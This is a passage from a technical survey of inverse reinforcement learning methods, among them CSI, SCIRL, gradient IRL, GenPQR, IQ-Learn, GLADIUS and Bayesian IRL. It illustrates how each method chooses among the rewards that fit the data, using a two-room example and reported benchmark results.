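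Here Δ_q is the largest gap between the best and worst scores in any state. The coefficient C' is close to 1 if the best policy for the learned reward resembles the expert's. The regression error ε_r is averaged over the expert's states but maximized over policies, so it includes errors on actions the expert never took.

CSI accepts almost any classifier and any regression method, but this makes its reward somewhat arbitrary. Adding a number c(s) to every score in state s leaves the classifier's choices unchanged but changes r_q by c(s) − γE[c(s')], which is potential-based shaping. Two classifiers that make identical predictions can therefore lead to different rewards. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, note that CSI aims to find a reward under which the expert is nearly optimal, rather than the expert's own reward. *Inverse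 Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also combines classification with regression, but it uses the log-probabilities of a noisy expert's actions as scores, so the differences between scores depend on how often the expert chooses each action.

### Guessing about unseen actions

The optimal expert's record in the two rooms contains only the transitions (A, go, B) and (B, stay, B). Suppose the classifier gives the expert's action a score of 1 and the other action 0. Both transitions then give r̂ = 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Nothing in these two examples would lead a regression to predict anything but 0.5 everywhere, and under a constant reward every policy is optimal. The classifier's scores distinguish the expert's actions from the others, but the learned reward does not, because the regression data contained only the expert's actions.

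Transitions for the missing actions would have solved the problem. Staying in A and going from B both lead to A, so each would have given a reward of 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. The expert's policy would then have been the only optimal one. Klein warns that a regression without such data could assign unseen actions a higher reward than the expert's.

When only the expert's records are available, CSI uses a heuristic that adds an artificial example for each action the expert did not take in each recorded state. It sets the example's reward to 1 less than the smallest r̂ in the data. In the two-room example, this reward is −0.5, the same value the missing transitions would have given.

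The match is a coincidence. Suppose another classifier gives the expert's action a score of 10 in A and 1 in B, and gives the other actions 0. It predicts the same choices, but r̂ is now 9.5 for going from A and 0.5 for staying in B. The heuristic again assigns −0.5 to going from B. An agent can then earn more by repeatedly returning to A to collect the 9.5, so the expert is no longer optimal. If the data had included the missing transition, its reward would have been −5, which is low enough to make returning unattractive. The heuristic can't reproduce this value because it ignores where an action leads.

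Even when the heuristic works, the resulting reward may do little more than encourage the agent to copy the expert. With scores of 1 and 0, the reward is 0.5 for the expert's action and −0.5 for any other. In the rewired rooms, where "go" leaves the agent in place, an agent with this reward would choose "go" in A forever, as a cloned policy would.

SCIRL has a similar gap, since μ_E(s, a) can be estimated from the expert's data only for the actions the expert took. Its heuristic sets the value for every other action to γ times the value for the expert's action. Klein gives the example of a car with dual controls. If the passenger briefly nudges the wheel, the driver corrects it and loses only a moment. The assumption is reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo, but Klein says it probably fails when even the slightest deviation can't be undone.

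The heuristic also fails in the two rooms, where mistakes are easy to undo. It assigns (0.5, 0.5) to staying in A and (0, 1) to going from B. With exact values for the expert's own pairs and a small λ, training then produces a reward of 1 in both rooms, which again makes every policy optimal. The heuristic treats a wrong action as a step that earns nothing, so a constant positive reward is enough to explain why the expert avoids such actions.

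Neither error bound covers these heuristics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* argues that they make model-free methods generalise wrongly. Its model-based alternative also uses the expert's choices to learn about unobserved transitions, but it has to solve the planning problem repeatedly.

### Tests on simulated cars

Klein and colleagues tested SCIRL on a simulated three-lane motorway. The expert's reward favoured speed and penalised collisions and leaving the road. The reward features distinguished 729 combinations of the car's position and speed and the position of the nearest other car. The researchers gave SCIRL between 9 and 400 expert transitions, repeated each test 50 times, and measured the average return over all states under the expert's true reward.

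SCIRL with its heuristic, trained on about ten transitions, did better than an ordinary classifier trained on 400. With about a hundred transitions, it matched Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, which used the exact dynamics, and both did nearly as well as the expert. One run of SCIRL on 400 transitions was about a hundred times faster than 70 rounds of the projection algorithm.

The set-up put the classifier at a disadvantage. It had a separate feature for each of the 3,645 combinations of state and action, so it had no basis for choosing an action in a state absent from the data. To turn SCIRL's reward into a policy, the researchers used the known dynamics, which let a planner choose actions in those states. The test is therefore good evidence for the reward, but it doesn't show that someone with only the expert's records could have driven the car.

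In his thesis, Klein added a test on mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The expert demonstrated the task from only part of the range of positions and speeds, but the learned policies had to handle the full range. Relative entropy IRL received 1,000 random trajectories of five steps each in addition to the expert's data. With 30 or more expert transitions, SCIRL's policies reached the goal in fewer steps than those of relative entropy IRL or a classifier. The planning step used the same random trajectories, so here too SCIRL's policies depended on more than the expert's data.

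Klein compared CSI with SCIRL on both tasks, using the heuristic versions and 100 repetitions. On mountain car, CSI was clearly better with 10 transitions, and the two were about equal with 30 or more. On the motorway, CSI was better by a small but statistically significant margin with 49 or more transitions.

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, showed how much the planning step matters. They gave several methods no data except five expert trajectories on the same motorway. To find policies for the rewards from SCIRL and relative entropy IRL, they used least-squares policy iteration, a standard method for planning from recorded transitions. It failed to converge on the expert data alone, but found good policies when they added 100 random trajectories of ten steps each.

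Piot and colleagues avoid the planning step by moving CSI's formula into the classifier. Their method, RCAL, adds a penalty to the classification loss:

(λ/N) Σ_j |q(s_j, a_j) − γ max_a' q(s'_j, a')|.

Each term is the size of the reward that the scores imply for one transition, so the penalty favours scores that imply zero reward almost everywhere, as in tasks where only reaching a goal is rewarded. The classifier's choices are the final policy. RCAL needed only 30 small decision trees to match SCIRL on the motorway with the random trajectories added, and it beat ordinary classification with or without them. It is better than SCIRL for someone who only wants to imitate the expert, but it outputs a policy for the original dynamics.

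Whether a reward is worth estimating for imitation also depends on the task. According to Piot and colleagues, *Learning from Demonstrations*, their earlier comparison of classification and IRL, found that classification works well when the expert's reward gives frequent feedback. It also found that IRL does better when rewards are sparse and the expert has to look far ahead.

### Gradient IRL

Pirotta and Restelli use another property of an optimal expert, which is that no small change to the policy can improve its return. Suppose the expert's policy π_θ has adjustable parameters θ, such as how hard a driver brakes at a given distance. For a reward w·φ(s, a), the return is w·μ(π_θ), and its gradient with respect to θ is Dw. Each column of the matrix D shows how one feature expectation changes with the parameters. If the expert is optimal, then

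Dw = 0.

Suppose there is one parameter, the strength of a controller's corrections, and two features, accuracy and low effort. If slightly stronger corrections raise the first feature expectation at a rate of 3 and lower the second at a rate of 1, the equation is 3w₁ − w₂ = 0. If the weights sum to 1, the solution is w = (0.25, 0.75). The expert must value low effort three times as much as accuracy, because otherwise a different correction strength would have been better.

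The observer first fits θ by behavioural cloning and then estimates D from the expert's trajectories. Column i is the average over trajectories of

Σ_t γᵗ φ_i(s_t, a_t) Σ_{l≤t} ∇_θ log π_θ(a_l|s_l).

The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so they drop out of this formula. Random variation in the expert's actions shows what happens when, for example, the expert brakes a little harder than usual. The method therefore doesn't have to guess about unseen actions, but the expert's actions must vary. If the expert is deterministic, Pirotta and Restelli's method requires either the dynamics or noise added to the policy.

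Because estimates contain errors, gradient IRL (GIRL) finds the non-negative weights w, summing to 1, that make D̂w as small as possible. These constraints rule out w = 0, but they also require the user to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. The minimization problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Pirotta and Restelli warn that if the smallest achievable gradient is still large, the best policy for the learned reward may be very different from the expert's.

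The noise must also be something the expert cannot remove. In the two-room example, the noisy expert goes from A with probability 0.8. If this probability is a free parameter, the gradient is zero only when going and staying are equally good, since otherwise the expert could gain by changing it. The same holds in B, so only rewards that make every policy equally good pass the test. Gradient IRL suits an expert such as a controller that has a fixed amount of random error and follows the best policy possible with that error.

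Pirotta and Restelli bound the error in the weights themselves, which the results for SCIRL and CSI do not. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the distance between the true and estimated weights is at most

√(2(1 − √(1 − (ε/ρ)²))),

where ε is the largest error in any column of D̂. The number ρ is small when the columns point in nearly the same direction, because the data then hardly distinguish the features. If ε reaches ρ, the bound is √2, the largest possible distance between two sets of weights, so it guarantees nothing.

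On a standard control problem with five reward features, a version that solves for w by linear algebra took under two seconds on 1,000 episodes, while the iterative version took between four minutes and an hour. On mountain car, the expert chose a random action 10 per cent of the time. With ten transitions, gradient IRL led to shorter journeys than SCIRL, CSI, relative entropy IRL or a classifier. With more data, SCIRL and CSI did slightly better, although their theory doesn't cover a nondeterministic expert. Modest noise evidently doesn't always ruin the heuristic versions in practice.

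The gradient is zero at the worst policy as well as at an optimal one, so a zero gradient does not prove that a policy is optimal. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a second-order test. Their method constructs its own reward features that make the gradient zero, then picks the reward that most heavily penalises deviations from the expert's policy.

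### Allowing for errors in the gradient

GIRL treats every entry of D̂ as equally reliable. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, correct this with Σ-GIRL, where Σ stands for the covariance matrix of the estimates. Their method minimises

(D̂w)ᵀ [Cov(D̂w)]⁻¹ (D̂w).

With a single policy parameter, this is the square of the number of standard errors between the estimated gradient and zero. A large gradient therefore adds little if its estimate is very uncertain. The optimization problem is no longer guaranteed to be convex, so the search may miss the best solution. If Σ is known, the bound on the average error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories.

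In a two-dimensional control task, Σ-GIRL recovered better weights and led to higher returns than GIRL and relative entropy IRL. The researchers had given the expert much more noise in one dimension than in the other to make the benefit easy to see. In a navigation task, about 30 trajectories were enough for Σ-GIRL to recover the expert's weights almost exactly. GIRL also did well, but CSI failed to find suitable weights. The expert's movements were random by design, which violated CSI's assumption of a deterministic expert.

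Ramponi and colleagues also use the method to group experts who share a reward. The algorithm alternates between estimating each expert's group and fitting one reward per group. In one test, two experts took different but equally good routes around puddles. The grouped records yielded the right weights, but one expert's records alone did not. The algorithm took under two seconds, while an earlier maximum-likelihood method took 61 to 93 seconds.

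The researchers then applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts, using 468,304 posts from the accounts that these 14 followed. For one group of four, the inferred weight on the popularity of shared posts was 0.78. The four were a bot, a company and two human-resources managers, so an interest in popular posts is plausible. But the researchers did not know which posts each user had seen, so they assumed that a user saw each one with probability 0.01. The inferred motives depend on that assumption, and the researchers had no known rewards to check them against.

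## Fitted IRL for an expert whose choices are noisy

CSI's reward depends on classifier scores that are partly arbitrary, but with a Boltzmann expert the scores have a definite meaning. At β = 1, the difference between two actions' log-probabilities in a state equals the difference between their Q-values. A classifier that estimates the probabilities therefore also estimates the Q-values up to one constant per state, which a normalisation fixes.

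Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut built a method on this idea in 2025, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, and have revised it since. The method, GenPQR ("Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward"), uses standard classification and regression tools to compute a normalised reward from the expert's transitions.

### From the policy to the reward

The user first chooses a normalisation of the form Σ_a ν(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s). The weights ν(a|s) are never negative and add up to 1 in each state, so ν is itself a policy, called the reference policy. If ν always takes "stay" and g is zero, the condition says that staying has zero reward. GenPQR then has three steps:

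1. Estimate the expert's policy π(a|s) by classification.
2. Treat log π(a|s) − g(s) as a reward and estimate the Q-function of the reference policy under it.
3. From each Q-value, subtract the reference policy's average Q-value in that state, then add g(s).

In symbols, step 2 solves

Q^ν(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) V^ν(s'), where V^ν(s) = Σ_a ν(a|s) Q^ν(s, a),

and step 3 computes

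r(s, a) = Q^ν(s, a) − V^ν(s) + g(s).

With a single reference action, V^ν(s) is just that action's Q-value. Substituting the first equation into the second shows why the result is correct:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) − V^ν(s) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) V^ν(s').

This is the log-policy reward after shaping with the potential −V^ν, so it fits the expert's behaviour. It also satisfies the normalisation, because the ν-weighted average of Q^ν(s, a) − V^ν(s) is zero.

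Step 2 doesn't need P(s'|s, a), because fitted Q-evaluation can solve the equation from recorded transitions. Fitted Q-evaluation resembles fitted Q-iteration, except that it evaluates a policy fixed in advance instead of searching for the best one. It starts with Q₀ = 0. In round k it gives each recorded transition (s_i, a_i, s'_i) the target

y_i = log π(a_i|s_i) − g(s_i) + γ Σ_a' ν(a'|s'_i) Q_{k−1}(s'_i, a'),

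which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then obtains Q_k by regressing the targets on the pairs (s_i, a_i).

GenPQR never has to find the best policy for any reward. To change the normalisation, a user can keep the estimated policy and repeat only the last two steps. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, a probability density replaces the action probabilities, and random draws from the reference policy can approximate the sum in the target.

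### The rewards in the two rooms

Suppose the noisy expert's record is long enough for the classifier to return the exact probabilities, and let "stay" be the reference action, with a reward of zero. Staying leads back to the same room, so its two Q-values depend only on themselves:

Q(A, stay) = log 0.2 + 0.5 Q(A, stay), which gives −1.61/0.5 = −3.22

Q(B, stay) = log 0.9 + 0.5 Q(B, stay), which gives −0.11/0.5 = −0.21

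Going leads to the other room, where the reference policy then stays:

Q(A, go) = log 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.21) = −0.33

Q(B, go) = log 0.1 + 0.5 × (−3.22) = −3.91

Subtracting the Q-value of "stay" in each room gives rewards of −0.33 + 3.22 = 2.89 for going from A and −3.91 + 0.21 = −3.70 for going from B. These match the stay-zero rewards computed earlier from the known dynamics. Fitted Q-evaluation approaches them in rounds:

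| Round | Q(A, stay) | Q(A, go) | Q(B, stay) | Q(B, go) | Reward for going from A | Reward for going from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 1.39 | −2.20 |
| 2 | −2.41 | −0.28 | −0.16 | −3.11 | 2.14 | −2.95 |
| 3 | −2.82 | −0.30 | −0.18 | −3.51 | 2.51 | −3.33 |
| Limit | −3.22 | −0.33 | −0.21 | −3.91 | 2.89 | −3.70 |

After one round, the rewards are the log-odds of going rather than staying, because the starting guess for future value is zero. Each further round takes one more future step into account.

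Now keep every state-action pair in the record but suppose that the door was locked throughout, and that the expert knew it. The transition (A, go, B) becomes (A, go, A), and (B, go, A) becomes (B, go, B). The classifier sees the same pairs as before, so its output doesn't change. The Q-values for staying don't change either, but those for going become

Q(A, go) = log 0.8 + 0.5 × (−3.22) = −1.83

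Q(B, go) = log 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.21) = −2.41.

With the door locked, the reward for going from A falls from 2.89 to 1.39 and the reward for going from B rises from −3.70 to −2.20, because only the immediate reward can then explain the expert's preference. When the door works, going also affects future value. Under the stay-zero normalisation, the value of being in A is 3.22 and that of being in B is only 0.21, so leaving A lowers future value by 0.5 × (3.22 − 0.21) = 1.50. The expert still leaves A four times out of five, so the reward for going must be 1.50 higher than when the door is locked.

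A method that uses only shuffled state-action pairs would give the same answer for both records. GenPQR gets all its information about the dynamics from the next states in step 2.

### Reference actions before GenPQR

The idea of working backwards from choice probabilities comes from economics. In 1993 Hotz and Miller pointed out that, for a softmax expert, V(s) = Q(s, a) − log π(a|s) for every action a. If the reference action has zero reward, applying this to the reference action gives

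V(s) = −log π(ref|s) + γ E[V(s')],

where s' is the state that follows the reference action. The unknown rewards have dropped out. To find V(A) in the two rooms, an observer can imagine the expert staying in A forever and add up 1.61 + 0.80 + 0.40 + …, which comes to 3.22.

In larger problems, Hotz and Miller's approach estimates the transition probabilities and then simulates long sequences of reference actions. Unlike Rust's earlier method from 1987, it does not have to solve the MDP again for each candidate reward, but it is model-based. Kang explains that the estimated transition probabilities become unreliable as the number of state variables grows, and that their errors build up over the simulated steps. In 2019, Adusumilli and Eckardt removed the transition model by estimating the same values from recorded transitions. One of their two methods repeats a regression, as fitted Q-evaluation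 does.

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to IRL with neural networks. Its method, DeepPQR, first estimates the policy, typically with adversarial IRL, and discards the reward estimated alongside it. It then estimates the Q-values of the reference action (the "anchor"), using only the transitions in which the expert took that action. Finally, it uses further regressions to estimate the Q-values of the other actions and the reward.

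Unlike DeepPQR, GenPQR fits a single Q-function to all the transitions and allows any reference policy. Using all the transitions helps only if the regression can generalize from one action to another. In a table, the entry for staying in A depends only on the records of staying in A, so GenPQR has no more data for that entry than DeepPQR does. The neural network in van der Laan and colleagues' experiments has a component that all actions share, so transitions for one action can improve the estimates for another.

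### How estimation errors affect the reward

Van der Laan and colleagues prove a bound on the root-mean-square error of the reward, averaged over the state-action pairs that the expert produces. The bound adds up the errors from stopping after a limited number of rounds, using a regression that can't represent the targets exactly, having too few transitions for the regression, and estimating the policy imperfectly. The error from stopping early shrinks in proportion to γᵏ after k rounds. Errors in the regression and the policy can grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), because they feed into the value of every earlier state.

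The bound also contains factors for how well the data cover the reference policy. One factor is the largest ratio of the reference policy's action probability to the expert's. With "stay" as the reference action in the two rooms, this ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, because the expert stays in A one time in five. With "go" it is 1/0.1 = 10. Using the expert's own policy as the reference gives a ratio of 1, but requires knowing the average reward g(s) that the expert earns in each state.

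Nearly deterministic experts are difficult because the method uses the logarithms of probabilities. Suppose the classifier estimates that the expert leaves B with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1. Its predictions of the expert's next action would be almost as accurate, but the reward for going from B would change from −3.70 to −4.50. The bound divides the policy error by the square root of the smallest action probability. Users can raise very small estimated probabilities to a minimum such as 0.01, which keeps the reward finite but adds some bias.

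Repeated regression can also diverge. Kang gives an example with two states, in which the first leads to the second, the second leads to itself, every reward is zero and γ = 0.99. The value estimate has a single weight θ and is θ in the first state and 2θ in the second, so θ = 0 is exactly right. Kang shows that small step-by-step updates diverge when 99 per cent of the data come from the first state. Full regressions also diverge on this data, multiplying θ by about 1.94 each round. GenPQR's bound would not help here, because it requires the regression to be able to represent the targets closely, and the targets are the same in both states while the estimates differ by a factor of two.

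### Tests of GenPQR

Van der Laan and colleagues compared GenPQR with DeepPQR in the simulated environment that DeepPQR's inventors had designed. It has states with five continuous variables, five actions, deterministic transitions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an anchor with zero reward. Each trajectory has ten steps. Both methods started from the same estimated policy, and the results are averages over 100 repetitions:

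| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | Squared error, DeepPQR | Squared error, GenPQR | Correlation with true reward, DeepPQR | Correlation with true reward, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR has a large advantage when anchor actions are scarce, but only a small one when they are plentiful. It also took about 30 per cent less time. Even the "rare" anchors made up 16 per cent of the data, so the table doesn't show what happens when an expert almost never takes the reference action. A second test made anchors scarcer by raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 while keeping the number of trajectories at 2,500, which cut anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

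A third test, with 20 actions, took its normalisation from a second dataset that recorded states and noisy rewards but no actions, such as hospital records that list outcomes but not treatments. The second dataset provided an estimate of the expert's average reward in each state, so the expert's own policy could serve as the reference policy. With 100 extra trajectories, GenPQR did about as well as with the zero-reward anchor. With 5,000, its squared error was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for the anchor version and 2.253 for DeepPQR. Giving GenPQR the exact policy and average rewards reduced the error to 0.097, so more than half of the remaining error came from estimating those two inputs.

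The tools used within a method matter as much as the choice of method. With 1,000 trajectories and common anchors, GenPQR had a squared error of 0.37 when plain behavioural cloning supplied the policy and 0.63 when adversarial IRL did. Replacing the neural network in the regression step with boosted decision trees raised the error to 1.07, above DeepPQR's 0.79. The correlation between the state-only reward from adversarial IRL and the true reward, which depended on the action, was about zero.

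The neural networks went through only eight rounds of fitted Q-evaluation. With γ = 0.9, the factor γᵏ is still 0.43, so the bound alone would not guarantee good results. The results may have been good partly because any error shared by all actions in a state cancels in step 3. In all of these tests, the expert followed the softmax rule exactly and the real reward satisfied the normalisation. The results are good evidence about estimation, but they don't show how well the method would work on human decisions.

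### Deep Inverse Q-learning

GenPQR estimates the policy fully before estimating any values. Several other methods adjust values and rewards together, and they differ most in how they choose among the rewards that fit the data.

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues introduced Deep Inverse Q-learning in 2020. It assumes a Boltzmann expert who uses the ordinary Q⋆, with the maximum in the Bellman equation. For any two actions a and b in a state, the log-odds then equal the difference in their Q-values, so

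r(s, a) − r(s, b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) − γ(E[max Q⋆ after a] − E[max Q⋆ after b]).

The algorithm alternates between solving these equations for the rewards and updating Q⋆ from recorded transitions. In the deep version, neural networks represent the rewards and Q⋆. The equations determine only the differences between rewards in the same state. A standard least-squares solver returns the smallest solution, in which the rewards in each state add up to zero. In the two rooms, this gives 0.59 for going from A, −0.59 for staying in A, 1.00 for staying in B, and −1.00 for going from B.

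The normalisation is therefore a zero sum, but it comes from the solver and not from an assumption about the expert. On Objectworld, a standard grid benchmark, methods in this family were up to several orders of magnitude faster than maximum entropy IRL because they solve the MDP only once. A version with added safety constraints learned to change lanes in a traffic simulator from the equivalent of 30 minutes of demonstrations.

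### IQ-Learn

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the reward as a separate unknown. Any function Q defines a reward through the soft Bellman equation,

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V_Q(s')], where V_Q(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a),

so the algorithm can search over Q alone. It maximises

E[r_Q(s, a)] − (1 − γ) E[V_Q(s₀)] − λ E[ψ(r_Q(s, a))],

where the first and last averages are over the expert's discounted state-action frequencies. The function ψ penalises large rewards, for example ψ(x) = x²/4, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

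Kang shows that the first two terms together equal the average of log π_Q(a|s), where π_Q is the softmax policy for Q. That is the objective of behavioural cloning. Shaping changes neither the policy nor this average, so only the penalty favours one fitting reward over another. With a very light squared penalty, IQ-Learn would choose the fitting reward with the smallest average square. In the two rooms, this differs from the rewards under both of the normalisations that GenPQR could use:

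| Rule for choosing among fitting rewards | Go from A | Stay in A | Stay in B | Go from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" has zero reward | 2.89 | 0 | 0 | −3.70 |
| Rewards in each room add up to zero | 0.62 | −0.62 | 1.03 | −1.03 |
| Smallest average square over the expert's choices | 0.07 | −1.18 | 0.45 | −1.62 |

All three rows reproduce the noisy expert's probabilities exactly. The second differs slightly from the Deep Inverse Q-learning result because it uses soft values. The third depends on how often the expert visits each room and takes each action, so changing the starting room would change its inferred reward even if the expert's policy and motives stayed the same. A heavier penalty would also pull the fitted policy away from the expert's.

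IQ-Learn is a strong imitation method, but it recovered rewards poorly in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025). In that paper's tests, it matched the expert's average return on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with three demonstrations. On a simulated version of Rust's bus-engine problem, its average error was about 114 per cent of the true reward with 50 buses and 119 per cent with 5,000. More data could not help much, because the error came mainly from which reward the penalty selected.

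Kang and colleagues attribute this to a Q-function that may not satisfy the Bellman equation. Kang's later lecture note explains more precisely that whatever Q the algorithm finds satisfies the soft Bellman equation for its own reward r_Q, but nothing ties r_Q to the expert's reward.

### Likelihood and an anchor in one objective

Kang and colleagues add the missing condition directly to the objective. They assume that the reward of one anchor action is known in every state. Their method minimises the average of

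−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a is the anchor] · (r(s, a) + γ E[V_Q(s')] − Q(s, a))².

The first term fits the expert's choices, which determines the differences between Q-values within each state. The second term is the squared Bellman error, computed only for the anchor action, whose reward is known. It determines the additive constant in each state's Q-values, which the choices don't reveal. With unlimited data and the same anchor action, the two terms together would identify the same reward as GenPQR.

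The second term is awkward to estimate because it contains an average inside a square. In the sticking door example, the targets for going from A were 1 three times in four and 0.5 otherwise. At the correct Q-value of 0.875, the Bellman error is zero, but the average squared distance of the targets from 0.875 is 0.047. This excess is γ² times the variance of the next state's value. It does no harm in fitted Q-evaluation, because the next values stay fixed during each regression. But an algorithm that adjusts all the values at once can reduce the excess by wrongly assigning the two next states equal values.

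To correct this, the algorithm trains a second function ζ(s, a) to predict V_Q(s') and subtracts γ²(V_Q(s') − ζ(s, a))² from the squared error of each transition. In the example, ζ would be 1.75, the average value of the next state, and the subtracted amount would average 0.047, which is exactly the excess. The full algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between improving ζ and Q, then computes the reward as Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a). It is model-free because it predicts the average value of the next state, not the probability of each next state.

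Kang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the best solution overall, although the objective isn't convex. The proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the slope of an objective can be small only where its value is close to the minimum, so descent can't stall at a poor solution. For neural networks, the condition requires sufficient width and depth. The networks in the bus-engine experiments had two hidden layers of ten units each, so the theorem may not cover them.

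In those experiments, a manager decides in each period whether to maintain an engine, at a cost that rises with its mileage, or to replace it at a cost of 5. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true reward:

| Buses | GLADIUS | Rust's method with exact dynamics | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 113 | 72 |
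| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 119 | 46 |

GLADIUS surprisingly beats Rust's method, which is given both the dynamics and the mathematical form of the reward. Kang and colleagues explain that the score covers the states the manager visits, which are mostly at low mileages. Rust's method was closer at a mileage of 10, which did not occur in one sample of 1,000 buses. The true reward for maintenance there was −10, and Rust's method estimated −10.12 while GLADIUS estimated −9.36. The comparison with IQ-Learn and cloning is also uneven, since neither can use the anchor's known reward.

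The method's resistance to irrelevant information is more impressive. The researchers added 100 variables that had no effect on anything, without marking them as irrelevant. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose to 11 per cent, while the errors of IQ-Learn and cloning were close to 300 per cent. A table of transition probabilities would be infeasible with that many states.

Kang and colleagues also argue that imitation is easier than inferring a reward, so behavioural cloning should do better at imitation. Their results on three control tasks only partly support this. On Lunar Lander, GLADIUS scored higher than cloning with one or three demonstrations and lower with seven or more, and most of the gaps were much smaller than the variation between episodes.

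### BiCQL-ML

*BiCQL-ML* has no anchor. It alternates between learning a Q-function for the current reward and updating the reward. The first step uses conservative Q-learning, a standard method for fixed data that keeps Q-values low for actions missing from the record. It minimises the average of

½(Q(s, a) − r(s, a) − γV(s'))² + α[log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)].

The second step fits the reward by regression to Q(s, a) − γV(s'), using the expert's transitions.

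The stated aim is to maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions, but the paper notes that this likelihood has no gradient with respect to the reward while Q is held fixed, so it uses the regression instead. However, the algorithm learns nothing from the regression alone. If Q solves the soft Bellman equation for the current reward, then Q(s, a) − γV(s') averages to that same reward, and the update leaves it unchanged.

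The conservative penalty drives the learning. The term in square brackets equals −log π_Q(a|s), so the penalty is lower when the recorded actions are more likely. The first step can use any transitions, not only the expert's, but if they include a poor performer's actions, the penalty makes those actions more likely too.

The shaping ambiguity also remains. *BiCQL-ML* proves convergence to a unique reward, assuming that each round brings any two candidate rewards closer together. Two rewards that differ by a shaping term don't get closer, because the term passes unchanged through both steps. The assumption can hold only if the permitted class of rewards excludes such pairs. The paper also assumes, without proof, that the demonstrations determine the reward.

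The experiments used four simulated robots that learn to walk or run. With one expert trajectory, policies trained on the learned reward did better than behavioural cloning and two other imitation methods on three of the four robots. ValueDICE, a method that matches the expert's state-action frequencies, was slightly ahead on the fourth, and with ten trajectories it was close behind on several tasks. The researcher trained the final policies in the simulator and didn't compare the learned rewards with the true ones. The results therefore show that the rewards are useful for training in the expert's environment, where any shaped version of a good reward would also work.

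### Loop-Free IRL

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, return to separate stages, this time for continuous actions. They start from a diffusion policy, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from the expert's actions. It shows how to change an action slightly to make it more typical of the expert, which amounts to the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. For a softmax expert, log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) up to a known term. Since V(s) doesn't depend on the action, this gradient is also the gradient of the Q-function.

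The method's first stage fits a Q-function with the right slopes and estimates the corresponding soft values. The slopes determine Q only up to a constant in each state, so the second stage chooses that constant, b(s). The third stage computes Q(s, a) − γV(s') for each transition and fits a reward function to the results by regression.

The method chooses the offset that minimises the average square of the implied reward, plus a small penalty on the offset itself. This is nearly the same rule as IQ-Learn's, and with the expert's data alone it would lead to about the same rewards in the two rooms. The method also sets the Q-value of every final state to zero, because no reward is possible once a task has ended. That fixes the offset in the final states, but elsewhere the choice still depends on a preference for small rewards.

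Loop-Free IRL was the fastest method on all six benchmark tasks, which included mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robot hand that turns a pen. In the smallest maze it took 0.43 hours, including training the diffusion policy, compared with 1.38 hours for the next fastest method. Chen and colleagues also found an average correlation of 0.77 between the learned and true rewards, against 0.69 for the next best method. Removing the offset made the results worse on every task where they tested this, so the second stage matters in practice even though its rule is partly arbitrary.

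To stabilize the Q-function, the first stage pushes the value of each recorded action above the values of slightly altered actions by a fixed margin, much as SCIRL does. This requirement suits a noisy expert poorly, because a Boltzmann expert sometimes takes an action when a slightly different one would have been better, and the margin then contradicts the slopes.

The method runs offline, but besides the demonstrations it needs recordings of a simple reference policy, which may act at random. It uses these recordings to help estimate the soft values and the reward. A robotics laboratory can collect them in an afternoon. For the hospital, they pose the same problem as the baseline trajectories of relative entropy IRL, so GenPQR or GLADIUS would be more realistic there.

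## Bayesian IRL and where the dynamics enter

Fitted methods return a single reward. Many rewards fit the data, and which one a method returns depends on an anchor, a penalty or a solver's default. Bayesian IRL instead gives each candidate reward a probability. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Their data are state-action pairs without next states, but the method also needs the dynamics to run.

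### The posterior over rewards

The observer starts with a prior p(r), a probability distribution over rewards that expresses what they believe before seeing any data. The likelihood p(D|r) is the probability that an expert with reward r would take the actions recorded in the data D. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

p(r|D) = p(D|r) p(r) / p(D).

For a Boltzmann expert who uses the ordinary Q⋆, the likelihood is

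p(D|r) = Π_i [exp(βQ⋆(s_i, a_i; r)) / Σ_b exp(βQ⋆(s_i, b; r))].

The product assumes that the expert follows one fixed policy, so each choice depends only on the current state. According to Rawat and Rust, this was the first likelihood-based IRL method with a softmax rule, which economists were already using.

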